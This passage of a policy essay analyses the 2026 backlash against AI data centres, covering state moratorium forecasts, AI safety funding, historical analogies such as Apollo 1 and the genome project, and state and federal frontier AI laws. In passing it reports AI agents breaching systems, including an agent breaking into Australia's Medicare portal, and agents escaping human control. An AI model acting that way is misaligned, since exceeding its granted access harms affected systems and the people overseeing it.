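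States also respond to the same events. A summer of blackouts would make moratoriums more likely in many states at once, and a federal law overriding them would make them less likely in every state. New York's order is due to last until July 2027 (Sataua 2026, *‘New York will lead the way’*). Many legislatures will have to decide before they know its results, so they may copy it because it is popular rather than because it worked.

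A simple way to account for states moving together is to imagine two equally likely futures. In one, moratoriums spread, and every state's chance is 1.6 times the figure in the table, so Maine's is 80% and Georgia's is 40%. In the other, moratoriums lose support and every chance is 0.4 times the figure in the table, so Maine's is 20% and Georgia's is 10%. Each state's average chance stays the same, but the states are now more likely to have the same outcome.

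| Number of additional states | If states decide independently | If they move together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| Exactly one | 31% | 25% |
| At least two | 57% | 51% |
| At least five | 2% | 5% |

The chance of at least two further moratoriums falls from 57% to 51%. It is 86% in the future where moratoriums spread and 16% in the one where they don't. Copying doubles the chance of no further moratorium and roughly triples the chance of five or more. A company with sites in many states therefore can't count on calm in other states to offset losses in one.

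The calculation holds each state's average chance fixed to isolate the effect of correlation between states. If one state's moratorium leads other states to act when they otherwise never would have, those averages also rise, and the forecast could exceed 57%.

About 50% is a reasonable forecast to publish, but its Brier score will be close to 0.25 whatever happens, so this question alone won't show whether the method is any good. Publishing the 13 state forecasts separately would be more useful, because a forecaster could then check whether, for example, the 5% states were safer than the 25% ones.

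### Do attitudes to today's AI predict attitudes to much stronger AI?

All the methods above assume that the next few years will resemble the recent past in some way. One argument against this is that people haven't yet seen the kind of AI that would alarm them. When they answer polls about AI, they are mostly thinking of chatbots, which respond only when prompted and have no lasting aims of their own. Their answers may not predict how they would feel about an AI that pursued its own goals for months and was better than people at most work.

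Supporters of this argument expect attitudes to change suddenly. People are bad at imagining hypothetical dangers, but they judge quickly once they can see one. Many technical experts dismiss the risk because they think such AI is far away, and they would lose that reason if it arrived. In early 2020, a few people who were alarmed about COVID persuaded their friends, who persuaded others, and attitudes changed within weeks. An AI that people saw as a rival rather than a tool might set off the same process.

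Stronger AI will probably grow out of today's systems, so present attitudes should provide some evidence of how people will react to it. Security breaches caused by AI agents have also been a partial test of public opinion, and the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed within about two percentage points since 2024. If AI improves in small steps, people may get used to each one and never experience a sudden change.

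COVID also killed people and closed schools, whereas an AI that is merely very capable might get a few days of news coverage, especially if the company that built it keeps it private. Max Harms, whose criticisms of *AI 2027* the AI Futures Project lists, doubts that the public will take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models.

Stronger evidence doesn't always lead people to agree. American belief in climate change fell for a few years after 2008, partly because the parties had taken opposing sides, even as the scientific evidence grew stronger. The same could happen with AI if voters come to see worrying about it as a sign of party loyalty.

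The disagreement is mostly about whether advanced AI will affect ordinary people suddenly and visibly. Today's polls will be a poor guide if it does, but a decent one if its effects are gradual or out of sight. The replies seem stronger for the near future, because capable agents have already arrived without much public reaction, but they weaken over longer forecasts. If there were a 5% chance each year of an event that overturned public attitudes, a one-year forecast could almost ignore it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such event would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

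## Would a backlash raise or cut money for AI safety?

Philanthropists expect to give between $1.3 billion and $1.9 billion in 2026 to AI safety, which covers research, testing and oversight meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. That is at least 14 times the combined annual budgets of the British and American government bodies that test AI models. Many of the largest donors own shares in AI companies, so a backlash that hurt the companies could cut safety funding too.

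### Where the money comes from

| Source | Latest annual figure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $1.3–1.9 billion expected in 2026 | Some funders also count other risks, and some grants appear twice |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million (about $80 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | How quickly the new money will arrive |
| US testing centre | $10–11 million | Congress has not settled the 2027 budget |
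| AI companies' own teams | Unknown | Companies publish no comparable totals |

The philanthropic figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. But the 2026 figure includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has allocated to catastrophic risks of every kind. If Coefficient gave AI safety the same amount as in 2025, about $409 million, the 2026 total would be closer to $1.3 billion.

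Even the higher total is only about a quarter of 1% of what the four largest companies are spending on capital projects this year.

### Companies' own teams

Outsiders can only guess what AI companies spend on safety. One attempt, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, uses a language model to sort the titles of each company's publications into safety and other work. It cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's list comes from an index of papers, while the other two lists come from the companies' websites, where they choose what to feature. Counting titles also doesn't measure how much staff time or computing power each project used.

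Companies have cut AI safety and ethics work before. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team as part of a much larger round of layoffs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders left in May 2024, one of them complaining that the team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI broke the team up. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

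Neither company was facing a public backlash or a fall in AI investment at the time. If local bans made computing power scarcer, safety researchers would have to compete even harder with paying customers for it.

Cash is less of a constraint, at least at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about catastrophic AI risk, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

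Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes some legal protection for safety spending. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. These arrangements allow the directors to spend on safety even when investors would prefer otherwise, but don't set a minimum amount.

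A backlash could also make companies spend more, to win back trust. Manifund reports that in October 2026, after months of publicity about AI agents breaking into other systems, Nvidia committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats up to £200 million in credits to use their models. But credits cost a company less than their face value and encourage researchers to depend on its products.

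Such gifts may not last. The leading AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million in October 2023, when public concern was also high. It has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

The effect of a backlash also depends on what the public is angry about. Opponents of data centres complain mostly about water, electricity and the quality of local life, so a company trying to satisfy them would pay for power plants or quieter cooling. That could improve its reputation without adding any safety researchers. A serious AI accident would give it a much stronger reason to spend on safety, especially if one company's failure threatened the others. Nuclear utilities faced that threat after Three Mile Island and founded their own inspection body.

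### Donors who own AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who together funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest $63 million round, were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient's two main donors. He made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta, so even his wealth outside AI start-ups is exposed to AI spending. Macroscopic, a Swiss charity that plans to give up to $100 million this year to AI and its other causes, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

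Some funders have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient said in October that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Its donors' wealth is still exposed to a fall in the market.

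Philanthropic funding for AI safety grew quickly in 2026, even as opposition to data centres grew too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with some of the same donors, originally expected $15 million to $25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million. Donors may have been responding to public concern or to more alarming AI systems, but many of them had also become much richer.

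Philanthropic funding for AI safety could grow much larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Only a fraction would reach AI safety, because donors have to sell their shares, decide how fast to give and choose among causes. A market crash would disrupt the first two steps, since donors would have less to give and some would wait for prices to recover before selling.

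Cuts could spread quickly because many safety organisations share funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Having several funders protects an organisation less when their wealth rises and falls together.

### Public money

Britain raised its safety funding after AI systems caused trouble. DSIT, the government department responsible for the AI Security Institute, had planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and hold it there until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). A year later, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spreads that evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the institute will have £100 million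 a year.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase in UK funding to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that had put pressure on governments. That link is plausible, but the same package also paid for chip design and investments in British AI companies, so the government was promoting AI as well as guarding against its risks.

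The institute's connection to that larger programme could become a weakness. Its original £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A chancellor who wanted to save money on an unpopular AI programme could easily cut the institute along with the rest of it.

The United States has had a stronger backlash against data centres than Britain, but its government spends far less on AI testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, gets about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report from November, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White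 House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The request would also cut the budget of NIST, the standards agency that contains the centre, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Most of that cut comes from dropping local projects that members of Congress had added, but the rest of NIST's budget would still shrink by 28%. The stated reasons for expanding the centre include American dominance in AI and testing for cyber and biological threats.

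Congress has considered larger sums without committing to them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Any authorised sum would still need a separate appropriation. The 2027 appropriations were unsettled as of early December, with a temporary funding law due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

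Few polls ask about public money for AI safety. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey asked about federal funding for AI research in general, and the majority who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI may want rules more than research grants. The sums under discussion should at least be easy to defend. Obernolte's $100 million would cost about 30 cents per American, while Gallup gave a figure of $225 per person when it asked about the Moon landing in 1961.

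Public money would probably not replace what donors lost in a crash. In an invented example, half of the $1.85 billion in expected philanthropy depends on AI shares, those shares lose half their value, and the donors cut their giving in proportion:

$1.85 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = about $460 million lost

Obernolte's full $100 million would cover little more than a fifth of that. Foundations can partly offset the drop in funding by spending more of their remaining money, but governments would need to increase safety funding on a scale that neither Britain nor the United States has considered.

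### NASA after the Apollo 1 fire

A fatal accident can bring safety money quickly. On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which made ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the rising pressure.

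NASA launched no more astronauts until October 1968. In the meantime, engineers removed flammable materials, fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Congress set up an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, to review the agency's work. These changes came while NASA's total appropriation was falling.

NASA did not keep giving safety priority through the longer decline. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, Senator Al Gore released figures showing that NASA had cut its quality-control staff by about 70% since 1970. Its total workforce had shrunk by only about 30%. The presidential commission that investigated the accident titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

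NASA's safety staff also lacked independence. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that the people checking the shuttle programme still relied on it for much of their funding. They recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

NASA had a strong reason to pay for repairs in 1967, because it could not send anyone to the Moon until the capsule was safer. An AI company can usually keep selling its product after an accident unless a government or its customers stop it. Safety budgets at AI companies would therefore probably rise less after an accident than NASA's did, and they could still shrink faster than other budgets once attention faded.

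### Did the collider's money go to other physics?

Cancelling the Super Collider brought no obvious extra money to the physicists in other fields who had opposed it. That is a discouraging precedent for any opponents of AI spending who hope that stopping data centres would free up money for safety.

Congress kept the $640 million it had planned for the collider that year, but used it to shut the project down. In later years, other scientists had no leftover collider money to draw on. The Energy Department's physicists had to compete with every other use of a tight federal budget to fund new projects.

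Particle physics did get some money in 1997, when the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's collider. This was a new decision, made four years after Congress cancelled the Texas collider, and the amount was about 6% of the roughly $9 billion that Congress had avoided spending.

The link would be even weaker for private AI spending. If a county blocks a $10 billion data centre, the company can build elsewhere, buy back shares or borrow less. None of that money goes to a safety laboratory unless a law or an agreement requires it.

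### The genome project's reserved share

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, did have such an arrangement. James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure, led the part run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When he took the job in 1988, he told reporters that some of the money should go to studying the project's ethical and social effects, apparently without consulting his superiors.

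NIH set aside about 3% of its genome project budget at the start, and later 5%, for research on subjects such as genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and how doctors should explain test results. The Energy Department, which ran the other American part of the project, reserved about 3%. In 1993, Congress made NIH's 5% a legal minimum, so a later director could not drop it. NIH's programme continued after the genome project ended and spent roughly $300 million in its first 25 years.

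Supporters of the programme can point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Researchers funded by the programme helped make the case for the law. But it passed 13 years after members of Congress introduced the first such bills, and campaigners and patients' groups deserve much of the credit.

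Critics thought the programme produced many academic papers and too little policy, because it had no formal way to turn research into rules. Some also doubted that scholars would seriously question the genome project while it was paying them. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's advisory group and resigned in 1996, later wrote that Watson had said he wanted a group that would talk endlessly and get nothing done.

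The reserved share created a steady field of research that did not need an accident to justify its budget each year, but it gave that field no power to delay or change the science. Most of the research also differed from AI safety work, which includes technical research on making the AI systems themselves safe.

### The case for a fixed share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued mainly that research on AI's abilities was far outpacing research on controlling it. A fixed share would keep safety work growing as fast as the spending that creates the risk, without relying on a few rich donors.

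Even the genome project's smaller percentages would produce very large sums from AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The other figures use $730 billion, the middle of the four largest companies' capital spending plans for 2026:

- 3% of the four companies' capital spending: $21.9 billion a year
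- 5% of the four companies' capital spending: $36.5 billion a year
- 5% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure: about $500 million a quarter, or $2 billion a year

At 5%, Anthropic alone would spend more than all the philanthropists on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026. It may already spend more than they do, but nobody outside the company knows what its safety work costs.

The field could not use $21.9 billion well at once. It employs a few thousand people, and split among 3,000 researchers, the money would come to $7.3 million each. Experiments on frontier models can use a lot of computing power, but people still have to design them and interpret the results. It would be more realistic to start at 0.5%, or $3.65 billion, and raise the rate over several years.

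A harder problem is deciding what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer, but also easier to sell. A company required to spend 5% on safety could meet the target by relabelling work it was already doing. An auditor could insist on a narrower definition, but that might exclude useful safety research that also improved the product.

If safety funding were set as a share of capital spending, a backlash that slowed construction would automatically cut safety funding too. Basing the payment on a three-year average would make the cut smaller. If capital spending were $730 billion, then $1 trillion, then $700 billion, a 3% share of the last year alone would be $21 billion, while 3% of the average would be $24.3 billion.

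OpenAI's handling of its 20% promise suggests that a voluntary share is unreliable. A compulsory levy paid to an independent body would be harder for a company to ignore or relabel, and avoid the conflict of interest that investigators found at NASA. But the companies would oppose it, and opponents of a new federal law usually have the advantage.

Collecting a levy doesn't guarantee that the government will spend it as intended. From 1983, American nuclear utilities paid the government a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold, to fund permanent disposal of their waste. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, but politicians could not agree on a site. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after losing a federal court case over it, and the country still has no permanent repository for the waste.

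## Would a backlash lead to rules for frontier AI?

Governments can regulate AI data centers or the models that run in them. Rules on data centers cover power, water, zoning and tax breaks, while rules on models cover testing, incident reports and limits on what companies may build or release. Most of the public anger in 2026 was about data centers. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, but two did so before most of the anger, and there is little evidence that it drove the third law.

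Local objections and safety were more closely connected for nuclear power. Neighbours objected to the same reactors that could melt down, so the rules that followed Three Mile Island dealt with both the objections and the risk of a meltdown. A data centre permit usually has nothing to do with the models a company will train there. A county can make the company use less water or pay for its own power lines, and the company can still train the same model.

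### What the three state laws require

The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Their strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All three laws define this as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

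| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

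None of these laws limits what a model can do or requires a government's approval before release. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Illinois's auditors cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can see its unredacted safety documents, but their job is to check whether it has followed the law and its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois law, pointed out that a company could pass an audit and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

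The reporting rules are also narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside tests and materially increases catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so a company might not have to report a similar breach in New York. The fines are also small compared with what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

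### Did public opinion help to pass them?

Before signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for an alternative. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that puts the group's recommendations into law. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law's 16 findings mention public trust, but not a public demand for regulation. When Newsom signed it, Heatmap's latest poll had found only 42% of voters opposed to a local data centre.

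New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. The changes went beyond the "clarifications" described in her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, and sets lower fines than the original proposal. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

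Less than four months later, the same governor put a pause on large data centres, going further than any other governor had on the buildings. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts this contrast, since most voters had an opinion about data centres and few could have heard of RAISE.

Public opinion is most likely to have mattered in Illinois. Legislators debated SB 315 in the spring of 2026, when opposition to data centres was growing fast, and kept its yearly audit over the objections of TechNet, a technology trade group. Dougherty reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. By comparison, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8 in California's Senate.

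But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, so legislators didn't have to choose between voters and the leading AI companies. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, justified it by citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility, not data centres. Public opinion may still have helped indirectly. A company that knows that about two thirds of Americans want more regulation has a reason to accept a mild law before legislators write a harsher one. Nobody has shown that this was why the two companies supported the bill.

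### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has tried to use public anger about data centres to get rules on AI models. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. Several concern the data centres themselves, including bans on subsidies and on raising consumers' electricity bills, and a local right to refuse construction. Others go well beyond the data centres, requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release and the companies to share their wealth with the public.

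Of the 16 statements by business leaders and scientists listed in the bill's findings, only one is about a data centre's use of electricity. Most of the others concern job losses, the danger of advanced AI or the need to regulate it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report published by PBS News as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

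In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill aimed at the models themselves. According to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

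The magazine *Reason* argued in November that this would criminalise today's AI. The criticism is fair, because current models already match people at many tasks and the summary doesn't define "broad". *Reason* also reported that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites AI agents that escaped human control as the reason for the bill and doesn't mention data centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) links the ban to data centres, noting that Sanders and Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former Trump adviser, both oppose them.

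Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, in February, before he introduced the data centre bill. He may therefore have started with data centres because he thought they were the more popular issue, rather than moving from buildings to models as the public did. Either bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

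### The fight over preemption

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a compromise but abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. Her concern had little to do with catastrophic risk, but the ban would have threatened SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the vote.

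Trump tried a different route that December, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements still applied, but said the risk of lawsuits was growing.

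The order instructed the drafters not to override state laws on child safety or, apart from general permitting reforms, on data centres, which are two of the subjects voters care about most. It did not protect state laws on frontier models, which suggests that the White House saw less political danger in overriding them.

The state laws matter more while Congress does nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together "essentially a national framework". Dougherty reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a company could hardly stop doing business there.

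Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 don't look like a simple response to voters:

- On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- On October 4 he announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
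- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

If losing Congress on November 3 had persuaded him to accept rules, his last statement should have been the most favorable to them, but it wasn't. Security incidents and his talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, may explain his milder remarks better than the election does.

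### The case for using public anger

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk welcome almost any hostility to AI, even if it has little to do with their own concerns. A whistleblower may be more willing to speak if the public is likely to sympathize. An ambitious attorney general has a reason to investigate an unpopular company. Companies that promise to behave well give activists and investors something to hold them to, even if they made the promise for publicity.

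Supporters of this view also argue that public opposition is better at stopping things than at starting them, which helps anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly. But Congress or another legislature would have to pass a new law to require safety tests, so this argument doesn't show that a backlash would lead to one.

A more deliberate strategy is to campaign on everyday harms and then direct the anger towards broader rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, using a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, so Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that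 most see it as one of a wider set of pressures on their lives.

AI may rank higher now. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). The countries and the question were different, so this can't establish a trend.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about human extinction came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

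This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the winning message would persuade anyone to contact a legislator. The focus groups gave some reason to doubt that it would. People who feared for their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer and often felt it was up to them to retrain. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks. None of the six themes was about electricity or data centres, which brought many people to hearings and local ballots the following year.

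Trippenbach and colleagues then argue that anger about one harm can produce rules that also reduce others. After a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could help reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

The 99 to 1 vote is an example of such a spillover, since concern for children and musicians helped to save the states' power to regulate frontier models. Opposition to data centres is less likely to spill over in this way, because neighbours who want cheaper electricity aren't asking companies to change their models, as parents who want safer chatbots already are.

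### The case against it

Anton Leicht, who criticised *AI 2027* for leaving out public backlash, also opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. According to Transformer, he fears that a movement trying to satisfy everyone would drop its most important concern, extinction risk, and that demands such as data centre moratoriums attract crowds but don't make good policy. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both.

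Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. A San Francisco protest against the race to build superintelligence drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in March 2026, so fear of extinction alone doesn't seem to attract many supporters yet.

Sanders's moratorium bill shows how imprecisely a popular rule can target frontier AI. It would cover any data centre that uses more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that draw a lot of power. A supercomputer for weather forecasting could meet that definition. Companies could still train frontier models in their existing data centres and improve those models with better methods rather than more computing power.

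Politicians could also divide more sharply along party lines. The superintelligence bill comes from two of the most left-wing members of Congress, and some Republicans may reject it for that reason alone. A milder law can still win Republican votes, as one did in Illinois, at least when leading companies support it.

Strict American building rules could push construction abroad. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The ban would not stop China from using its own chips, and allies would probably resent having to copy American labour and environmental rules. Laws on models are harder to escape by moving. RAISE applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so a company can't avoid it by putting the servers in India.

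The hardest problem is that politicians can satisfy much of the public without regulating the models, and "distraction" seems to me the wrong word for it.

If AI companies pay for their own electricity and households' bills stop rising, many opponents may lose interest before any legislature passes a stricter law on models. Some people who dislike AI also think the companies exaggerate what it can do, and they may dismiss a proposed ban on superintelligence as more hype.

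### How the industry has responded

AI companies have supported some mild laws while trying to prevent stricter or conflicting ones. They have much less reason to object to a few similar state laws than to fifty different ones. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that the federal government was well placed to lead on safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could set a national direction if their laws matched.

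The industry also spent heavily on the elections. According to Transformer, the Leading the Future network had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring and claimed to have raised $140 million. The larger figure equals $1 for every $5,200 of capital spending the four largest companies plan for 2026. The network struggled to turn its money into victories in November, but its donors could easily afford to try again.

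AI money went to both sides. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The November results are also weak evidence that voters want rules on models, because the winners who criticised the industry mostly talked about data centres and electricity bills.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has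 a perplexity of 5. Lower scores are better, so each limit would be a minimum score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model could then become much better at hacking, for example, without predicting text any better.

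The proposal came four weeks after the election, but there is no evidence that the election prompted it. It would not lower electricity bills or save water. Brockman is also helping to fund Leading the Future while proposing limits that companies would agree on among themselves. Those positions are compatible, but OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power for safety research, which is a reason to want an outside body to enforce any limit.

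### Signs that opposition is moving from buildings to models

Polls could show the change first. If Gallup again asked opponents of data centres why they object, and many more cited AI itself than in April 2026, opposition would be moving towards the models.

State legislatures will provide firmer evidence starting in January 2027. Moratorium bills in Texas, Maine or Virginia could tie the end of a pause to safety testing, as Sanders's bill does, or only to electricity and water. New laws on models could require developers to get approval before release, instead of requiring them to publish plans. If Republicans in Congress co-sponsored even a narrow ban on AI that builds better AI, that would suggest the issue was spreading beyond the left.

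What local groups do after a victory would also show how far their concerns extend. If they stop campaigning once a county makes data centres pay their own way, they were mainly worried about the building, but if they start asking their state legislators about AI testing, their concerns have widened.

The clearest test could come if Congress considers a bill that overrides state laws on frontier models but, like Trump's order, leaves data centre rules alone. People who care only about local construction would have no reason to fight it.
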